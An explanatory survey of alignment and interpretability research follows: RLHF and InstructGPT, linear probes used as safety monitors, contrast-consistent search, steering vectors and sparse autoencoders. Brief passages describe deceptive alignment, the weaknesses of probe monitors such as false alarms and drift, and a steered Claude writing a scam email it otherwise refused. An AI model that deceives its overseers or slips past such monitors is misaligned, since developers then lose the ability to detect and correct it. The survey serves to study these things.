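OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next token of web text, not to do what a user asks. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more requests for stories. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train GPT-3 to do what users ask.

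They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good replies that about 40 contractors had written, using around 13,000 prompts. For 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine replies from the models, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and a reward model learned from the pairs with the same formula as in 2017. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to maximise

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

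Here r is the reward for reply y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model after the first step. The second term penalises replies that have become much more probable than they were under π₀. The penalty is 2.3β for a reply that is now ten times as probable. Without it, the model could more easily drift towards strange replies that the reward model overrates. The team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at tasks such as translation.

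The contractors preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%) in tasks such as summarising a given text. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3.

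InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when explicitly prompted to. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories instead of rejecting the premise. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors whose preferences they used were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

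Both papers tested fairly narrow claims directly. Christiano and colleagues checked their claim that human feedback could replace a hidden score by comparing the results with that score. Ouyang and colleagues claimed that people would prefer the new model's replies when it was given real customers' prompts, so they asked people which replies they preferred. The early evidence for influence functions in deep networks was much less direct.

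### Alignment or capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has lasted because it works and companies use it. People still argue about whether its success made AI safer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, in late 2022, investment in AI rose sharply, which many alignment researchers did not want.

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. Around 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how such training might fail later. More ambitious proposals, such as debate (in which AI systems argue and a person judges), use many of the same components.

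He also thinks that RLHF added little to commercial progress. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thinks supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. If researchers had avoided it, he argues, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, which would have made later progress more abrupt.

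Oliver Habryka, the main critic in the comments below Christiano's post, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for its erratic behaviour in early 2023 and had apparently been through supervised training but not RLHF. This would be good evidence if true, but this account of its training was an outsider's guess. The two also estimated the damage. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Their estimates are closer together than the tone of the argument would suggest.

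*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that self-described alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did roughly what someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done. They first scaled up language models and then added RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had doubted that RLHF would work on Sparrow, an early DeepMind chatbot, but later concluded that a real chatbot needed it. The essay also rejects the argument about abrupt progress, because people can use it to justify speeding up almost anything. Its author thinks researchers who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with power, but does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

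The essay misreports one piece of its evidence against Christiano's view of supervised training. It says the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that lost to the small InstructGPT model had been through supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues name plain GPT-3 in that comparison, so the result combines the effects of the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning. Another result in their paper supports the essay's case better. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. RLHF therefore did add something substantial for users, but it is unknown whether a larger set of good dialogues would have closed the gap.

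Christiano's strongest argument, that RLHF would lead to work on harder problems, has limited support so far. The essay claims that the promised next step essentially never came, since companies replaced human judgements with AI judgements instead of developing principled ways for people to check AI. Even the defenders in the 2023 discussion conceded that most follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3. Debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than expected, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. Barez and colleagues count RLHF among the standard safety measures but don't consider it robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while it pursues other goals. RLHF has clearly been useful for alignment in the everyday sense of chatbots that do what users ask, but its value for the problems that most worried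 its inventors is much less certain.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a very simple classifier. Given an activation a, it computes

p = σ(w·a + b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for malware. They run a few thousand labelled requests through the language model, record the activations at one layer, and adjust w and b until p is near 1 for malware and near 0 for everything else. The language model itself does not change.

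Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes in 2016 as a diagnostic tool. Barez and colleagues date the first boom in probing to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained information about parts of speech, semantic roles or sentence length, and built up a large catalogue of what they found.

But a high score is ambiguous, because a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn the task itself from almost any activations that identify the words. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be class 7 and "run" always class 2. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on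 the control task. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points.

On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. On a harder grammatical task, predicting which words depend on which, the small networks were more accurate. Hewitt and Liang could make those networks more selective while losing little accuracy, though dropout, the most popular way to constrain them, often didn't help.

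*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this one. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. In the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label, which is quite unlike natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a large model or a lot of data to be accurate gets a worse score, so researchers don't have to tune it against a control task.

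Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The study scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes at the relevant layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

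None of these controls can show that the language model uses the information a probe finds. A layer may encode a sentence's length even if nothing later in the network depends on it. This is a serious problem for explaining the model's computation, but much less of one for detecting malware requests, where the probe only has to catch them reliably.

### Probes as monitors

Interest in probes has revived mainly because they are useful for detection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, describes how researchers turned probes from a diagnostic tool into a safety monitor. It cites studies from 2025 in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than text classifiers. Newer designs combine information from many tokens, for example with a moving average, so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

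Probes need little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that a probe can score every token as the model writes it and raise an alarm mid-reply. A second language model that reads the text adds computation and delay each time it runs.

The same paper notes that several problems still keep probes from being widely adopted. The software that serves the language model has to include the probe, or the savings disappear. Accuracy is also difficult, especially in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may ask nearly the same question. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

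A high AUROC can hide this problem and others. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites one detector that scored 0.998 but may not have been identifying malicious content, and another that scored 0.94 but could make an AI agent less successful when its warnings triggered an intervention. A probe can also go out of date when developers update the model.

These are ordinary engineering problems, and developers can measure all of them on labelled data. In 2019 researchers typically used probes to claim that a model represents some property, which is hard to test. Now they typically claim that a probe detects a property with a given error rate and amount of compute, which they can test against obvious baselines. Probes lasted partly because researchers found a use for which the old objection matters less.

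### Contrast-consistent search

A supervised probe needs labels, which nobody has for some important questions. Users can't label an AI system's statements as true or false if the system's knowledge exceeds theirs. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this situation in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to recover the knowledge stored in a model even when its answers are false.

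CCS starts from yes-or-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both, and researchers record the activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", which removes most of the trace of the word itself. A linear probe of the usual form then gives the probability that each statement is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Instead of matching labels, training minimises the sum of two terms:

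L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. That term alone would allow the useless answer of 0.5 for everything, so the second term is small only if one of them is near 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
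| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

If CCS assigns a probability of 0.9 to the "Yes" version of a question and 0.1 to the "No" version, the loss is only 0.01, and CCS answers "Yes" with an average probability of 0.9. But swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss, so CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "Yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. They also described a way to make this choice, in principle, without labels.

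"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models with ten sets of questions, from film reviews to common sense. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on most of the test material. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one answer. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as the accuracy of the models' own answers. A supervised probe reached 83.7%.

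The most exciting result involved misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could recover a model's knowledge even when the model's output contradicted it. However, a footnote adds that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. The misleading prompts hardly affected most of the other models. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test.

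Their paper also gave a reason to doubt its central claim, that truth has a consistent structure which few other features share. They tried a simple alternative that takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most (the top principal component). This method doesn't use consistency, but it scored 70.1%. In May 2023, Scott Emmons pointed out that it achieved 97% to 98% of the performance of CCS, so most of CCS's performance apparently came from the contrast pairs.

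Other researchers extended the method. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) adapted it from yes-or-no questions to rankings, and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) tried different loss functions.

### Why arbitrary features satisfy the same loss

A year after CCS appeared, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the consistency argument fails. A probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is any property of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe's total loss is therefore 0, lower than the 0.01 for a sensible answer about cats, even if h has nothing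 to do with truth.

They also proved that any CCS probe can be converted into one for an arbitrary property without changing the loss, if the loss treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. The conversion replaces both probabilities p with 1 − p wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, which give the same loss.

Despite these proofs, CCS might find knowledge in practice, because a linear probe can't represent every property and training might favour knowledge over the alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then asking whether each review was positive. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting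 weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another, the prompt only explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. This matters for alignment because a language model may represent the beliefs of many different people, and each person's beliefs can be consistent.

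Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, in the first Alice experiment, the probe might instead have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion. But a probe that matches words doesn't detect the model's knowledge either, so the result still counts against CCS.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair to the method for cases in which another feature is more prominent than knowledge. It groups the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. This can remove a distraction like "Banana", but it cannot distinguish a model's knowledge from its representation of Alice's beliefs.

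The supervised probe and CCS use the same activations and the same linear function, so the supervised probe lasted because of its labels. The labels specify which of many consistent features the training should find. A supervised baseline worked well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. CCS was also hard to justify from the start, because researchers could only check it on questions with known answers, where a supervised probe was more accurate. On questions without known answers, the only reason to trust CCS was the argument about consistency, which turned out to be wrong.

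CCS therefore fits the definition of a fad, although a small one. The problem it was meant to solve remains. Supervised probes don't solve it, because they need accurate labels for things people may not know. Farquhar and colleagues don't settle which approach has the harder task.

### Steering vectors

Contrast pairs remained useful for another purpose, changing what a model does. To build a steering vector for flattery, for example, researchers collect flattering replies and similar replies without flattery, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

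v = mean(a with flattery) − mean(a without flattery)

While the model writes, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations at that layer:

a′ = a + αv

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). With α = 1, an activation of (1.5, 4) becomes (3.5, 4), which should make the reply more flattering. With α = −1, it becomes (−0.5, 4), which should make the reply less flattering. The method needs no further training, and users can change α at any time, but values of α that are too large usually turn the text into nonsense.

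Several groups published results on steering vectors in 2023. Alexander Turner and colleagues built vectors from as little as one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used them to change the mood or topic of GPT-2's text. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted activations in a direction associated with true answers. This roughly doubled a small chat model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In December, Nina Panickssery and colleagues built vectors by averaging over many multiple-choice questions, and used them to steer Llama 2 towards or away from behaviours such as flattery and refusal. These vectors still had an effect after ordinary fine-tuning and when combined with written instructions.

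Average effects like these can be misleading. Suppose a vector moves 70 out of 100 replies by 2 points in the intended direction and the other 30 by 1 point in the opposite direction. The average is 1.1 points in the intended direction, but the vector makes the behaviour worse in almost a third of cases. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), by Daniel Tan and colleagues, found this kind of variation. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Part of the apparent success also came from irrelevant biases, such as a preference for the answer labelled "A". Many vectors worked on new prompts, but some stopped working after reasonable changes in wording.

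In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, automated the process. A user describes a trait, and a language model writes instructions that encourage or suppress it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The model being studied answers the questions under both kinds of instructions, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations for the two sets of replies. The main traits studied were evil, flattery and making things up.

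They also measured how far activations lie along these vectors, which can reveal that a model's character is changing during fine-tuning or flag training examples likely to change it. To limit such changes, they added the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. When the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. This method reduced the unwanted change and damaged the model's general abilities less than steering after training did. The experiments used fairly small open models, and another language model judged how strongly each reply expressed the trait, so the scores are partly a proxy.

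Many groups still use steering vectors in research, and they take little effort to build. They are less proven as a safety measure. They work on average but sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect, so a developer who needs a chatbot never to flatter its users can't rely on them. Detecting a trait is a less demanding use, because a person can check the flagged cases before anyone changes the model. After 2023, researchers also began using steering vectors and probes as baselines for sparse autoencoders.

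## The rise of sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

To train a linear probe or build a steering vector, a researcher first has to choose a property to look for, which leaves out properties nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require this choice. Researchers train it on a language model's activations without labels, get thousands or millions of directions, and then try to work out what each one means. They hoped these directions would be the model's own features, so that a person could read through a list of what the model represents.

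### Superposition

Neural networks are much harder to interpret because some neurons represent more than one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees only that this second neuron has activated can't tell which of these caused it.

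*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposed the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent many more useful features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. This requires the features to be sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, very few words in a typical text refer to Martin Luther King.

The simplest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so the network must either drop the third feature or let the directions overlap. If the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

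d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores features of strength x₁, x₂ and x₃ as h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃. It reads feature i back as ReLU(dᵢ·h). If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, then h is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so all three readings are correct. If the first two features are present, each with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features at half their strength. If all three are present at that strength, the directions cancel and all three readings are 0. Superposition is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together.

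It also depends on the ReLU. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues give the loss, with equally important features, as roughly

Σ (1 − |dᵢ|²)² + Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first sum penalises missing features and the second penalises overlap. The triangle has six such pairs, each contributing 0.25, for a total of 1.5. Dropping the third feature costs only 1, so a linear network does better with two features.

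The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more of them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found features arranged in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, but they thought it was "very unclear" how much of this would carry over to real networks.

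Neurons can also have several meanings for reasons other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to the first input, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two of them, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Partly because of this effect, the Anthropic team gave up trying to train models without superposition and turned to separating the features after training.

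### How a sparse autoencoder works

If every activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list, researchers can sometimes recover the list from the activations alone. Neuroscientists had used this idea, called sparse coding, to study the visual cortex since the 1990s. Sparse autoencoders approximate sparse coding with less computation. According to *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using them to discover unknown patterns, early versions from 2011 and 2014 worked directly on images and found features such as edges.

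An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each latent i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ in proportion to these strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

There are usually many more latents than numbers in the activation. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, raises the loss when latents are active, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from only a few latents. The directions dᵢ have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

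The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent is active, its correct strength is 5, and λ is 1. The SAE then minimises (5 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 4.5. The SAE therefore underestimates strengths even if every direction is right.

Training gives each latent a direction but no description, so researchers have to find out what it responds to. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues automated this step in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), using a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. They recorded each latent's activations on 50,000 short fragments of web text and had GPT-4 write a label based on five of the fragments that activated it most. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the latent's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.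 The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Among the labels for the first five latents in one layer, one about the letter W scored 0.55 and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means it did not help.

These scores can be too high for broad labels. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the example of a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score even though the unit is inactive for most uses of the word, because the score depends mainly on whether the label covers the cases where the unit is active. Gao and colleagues say the problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose units are more specific.

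### From artificial data to a one-layer model

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge started the wave in December 2022 with *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from Conjecture, an AI safety company. They made artificial activations from a known set of directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and tested whether an SAE could recover them. They scored the SAE by matching each true direction with the most similar learned one and averaging the similarities. It recovered the directions almost completely for a fairly wide range of penalties, and still worked with up to eight times as many latents as true directions. This surprised them, because an SAE might have reconstructed the activations well from entirely different directions.

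Their results on a real language model were weak. Nobody knows the true features of such a model, so they looked for indirect signs of success, such as whether SAEs of different sizes learned the same directions. These SAEs mostly learned different directions. They also suggested, very tentatively, that a model with activations of only 256 numbers might have over 100,000 features, in which case extracting the features of a large model could take more computation than training it. Sharkey later regretted giving the number because readers took it too seriously. He also said the language-model results were "underwhelming", and guessed that the report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

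Outsiders replicated the result on artificial data in June 2023 in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which mentions two further replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. But this evidence only showed that the method works if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and whether that was true of language models was still in question.

Two teams published much better results on language models that autumn. Cunningham and colleagues, whom Sharkey supervised, used small open Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Their latents got higher label scores than individual positions in the activation, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods. The advantage was large in early layers, but by layer 4 one of the older methods did about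 as well, and in the last layer there was little improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. In a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". Changing a fairly small number of latents switched the model's prediction to another name, while principal components required more changes. They hoped such work would lead towards "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that researchers could use to guarantee it would not behave dangerously. Their results were a long way from this. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the small model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, rose from 25 to 40.

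Bricken and colleagues chose an even simpler model, with a single layer and 512 neurons, but studied it in much more detail. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and concentrated on one with 4,096. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated this latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Setting the latent to a high value made the model produce Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a very similar latent.

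The Arabic latent was hand-picked, so Bricken and colleagues also rated a wider sample. One of them scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. In an automated test, a language model used the labels to guess which words a unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is good evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, at least in a very small model.

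As a control, they also shuffled the language model's weights and trained another SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens such as "file", and most of the others made little sense to them. They concluded that the original latents reflected something the model had learned. The control relied largely on their own judgement, however, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported that standard SAE quality scores were broadly similar for random and trained models.

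### Scaling to Claude and GPT-4

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. Anthropic reached that goal first, in May, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model.

Many latents responded to fairly abstract things. One activated on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to mistakes in code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to a spelling mistake in English prose.

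Templeton and colleagues then tested how setting latents to artificial values changed the model's behavior. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the code-error latent made the model report an error in correct code, while lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. When they raised a latent for scam emails, the model wrote an email asking for a million dollars, which it otherwise refused to do.

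These demonstrations were memorable, and Anthropic let the public talk to the bridge version for a day. The software developer Simon Willison wrote of "big advances" in interpretability. The demonstrations are also evidence that the labels were accurate. Templeton and colleagues had chosen each label by looking at which texts activated the latent, so the label could easily have failed to predict the effect of changing the latent. In a random sample, latents were again easier to interpret than neurons. But much of the paper is about selected examples, and it compares the latents with probes and steering vectors in only a few cases.

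Templeton and colleagues were cautious in their safety claims. They found latents for deception, power-seeking and flattery, but warned that a model can represent lies without telling any. They had no rigorous way to check whether the latents captured the model's computation. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning none activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers also thought they had probably missed most of the features, and that finding them all with existing methods would take more compute than training Claude had taken. The Conjecture team had raised the same worry in 2022.

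OpenAI followed in June with a paper by Gao and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead, mainly because they initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. They released their code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2.

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions. Students and small groups could now study SAEs on reasonably capable models without training their own.

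### The race among variants

Researchers also competed to improve the SAE itself, mostly by changing the rule for which latents are active. Suppose the encoder gives four latents the values 5, 2, 0.3 and −1. The original design keeps the first three, although 0.3 may be noise, and the L1 penalty shrinks all three.

| Variant | How it selects latents | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Gated (April 2024) | One part of the encoder decides which latents are active, another how strong they are | Avoid shrinkage by penalising only the first part |
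| TopK (June 2024) | Keeps the k largest values, here 5 and 2 if k is 2 | Set the number of active latents directly, without an L1 penalty |
| JumpReLU (July 2024) | Keeps values above a threshold learned for each latent, and leaves them unchanged | Remove weak activations without shrinking strong ones |
| Matryoshka (from December 2024) | Trains nested groups of latents, each of which must rebuild the activation alone | Keep general features from breaking up into narrow ones |

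Google DeepMind researchers developed the Gated and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, and Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. Gao and colleagues adapted the TopK version from a 2013 design.

Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, which the sparsity penalty can cause. Suppose one latent stands for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake". The SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the snake latent and switching the general latent off for that word. The general latent then fails to activate on a word that fits its label. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the input without the narrower ones, so they are less prone to such gaps.

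Most of this work aimed to improve the trade-off between the average number of active latents and the reconstruction error. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes earlier research as extensively focused on this trade-off. Both measures take little compute and are easy to compare, and the new variants improved them. With the same number of active latents, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the original design, and its advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

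Both numbers are proxy metrics for understanding, though, and a better score need not mean better latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct activations perfectly with one active latent at a time, but it would explain nothing. Templeton and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with another function, which improved the proxy metrics but made the latents harder to interpret, and they didn't know why. Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, have slightly worse reconstruction but more coherent latents.

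Automatic label scores are closer to the goal but have the problem with broad labels described above. The Google DeepMind team found the scores useful in April 2024 but warned that they might introduce systematic biases.

### The loss-recovered problem

Another common score measures how much an SAE damages the language model. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, let the model continue, and measure its loss at predicting the next token. They usually compare this with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

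loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

If a model's normal loss is 2.0, its loss with the SAE inserted is 2.5, and its loss with zeroed activations is 12, the SAE has recovered 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%, of the loss, which seems excellent.

But zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction looks good next to it. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 4.5, the same SAE would have scored 80%. Comparing with smaller models is more informative. If every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by about a tenth, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.5. Inserting the SAE would then raise the loss as much as cutting the training compute by 99%.

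Real SAEs show the same gap. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They reported the compute comparison in the main text and put the 98.2% figure in a footnote because they considered it misleading. Bricken and colleagues had reported recovering 79% of the loss with their main SAE and 94.5% with a larger one. They advised readers to take these numbers with "a significant grain of salt", partly because each further improvement probably requires many more features than the last.

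Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, warned in 2024 that many people outside the field had not realized how much sparse autoencoders (SAEs) degraded the models they were inserted into. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available typically reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The best result he knew of, for GPT-4, involved only a single layer. Tracing a computation through several layers would require inserting several SAEs, possibly with even more damage. He partly blamed the way papers presented their results. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, but the two look the same on an ordinary graph. He acknowledged that most papers' scores were hard to convert into equivalent compute, so he couldn't rule out that some SAEs did much better.

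The replies mostly accepted the point. One researcher strongly supported measuring damage in compute, but wanted a second measure for how well people can explain when each latent activates. Another agreed that the damage was real and easy to overlook, but said that it is hard to convert accurately to compute. He guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway and thought researchers should judge them on downstream tasks.

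Arthur Conmy, who worked on Gated SAEs, had answered similar criticism of that paper earlier in the year. His team used zeroed activations mainly to stay consistent with Anthropic's earlier work. He thought the compute measure was useful but demanding to calculate, because it requires knowing how smaller language models perform. He saw it as a supplement to loss recovered. His team also agreed to publish the raw losses so that readers could rescale them.

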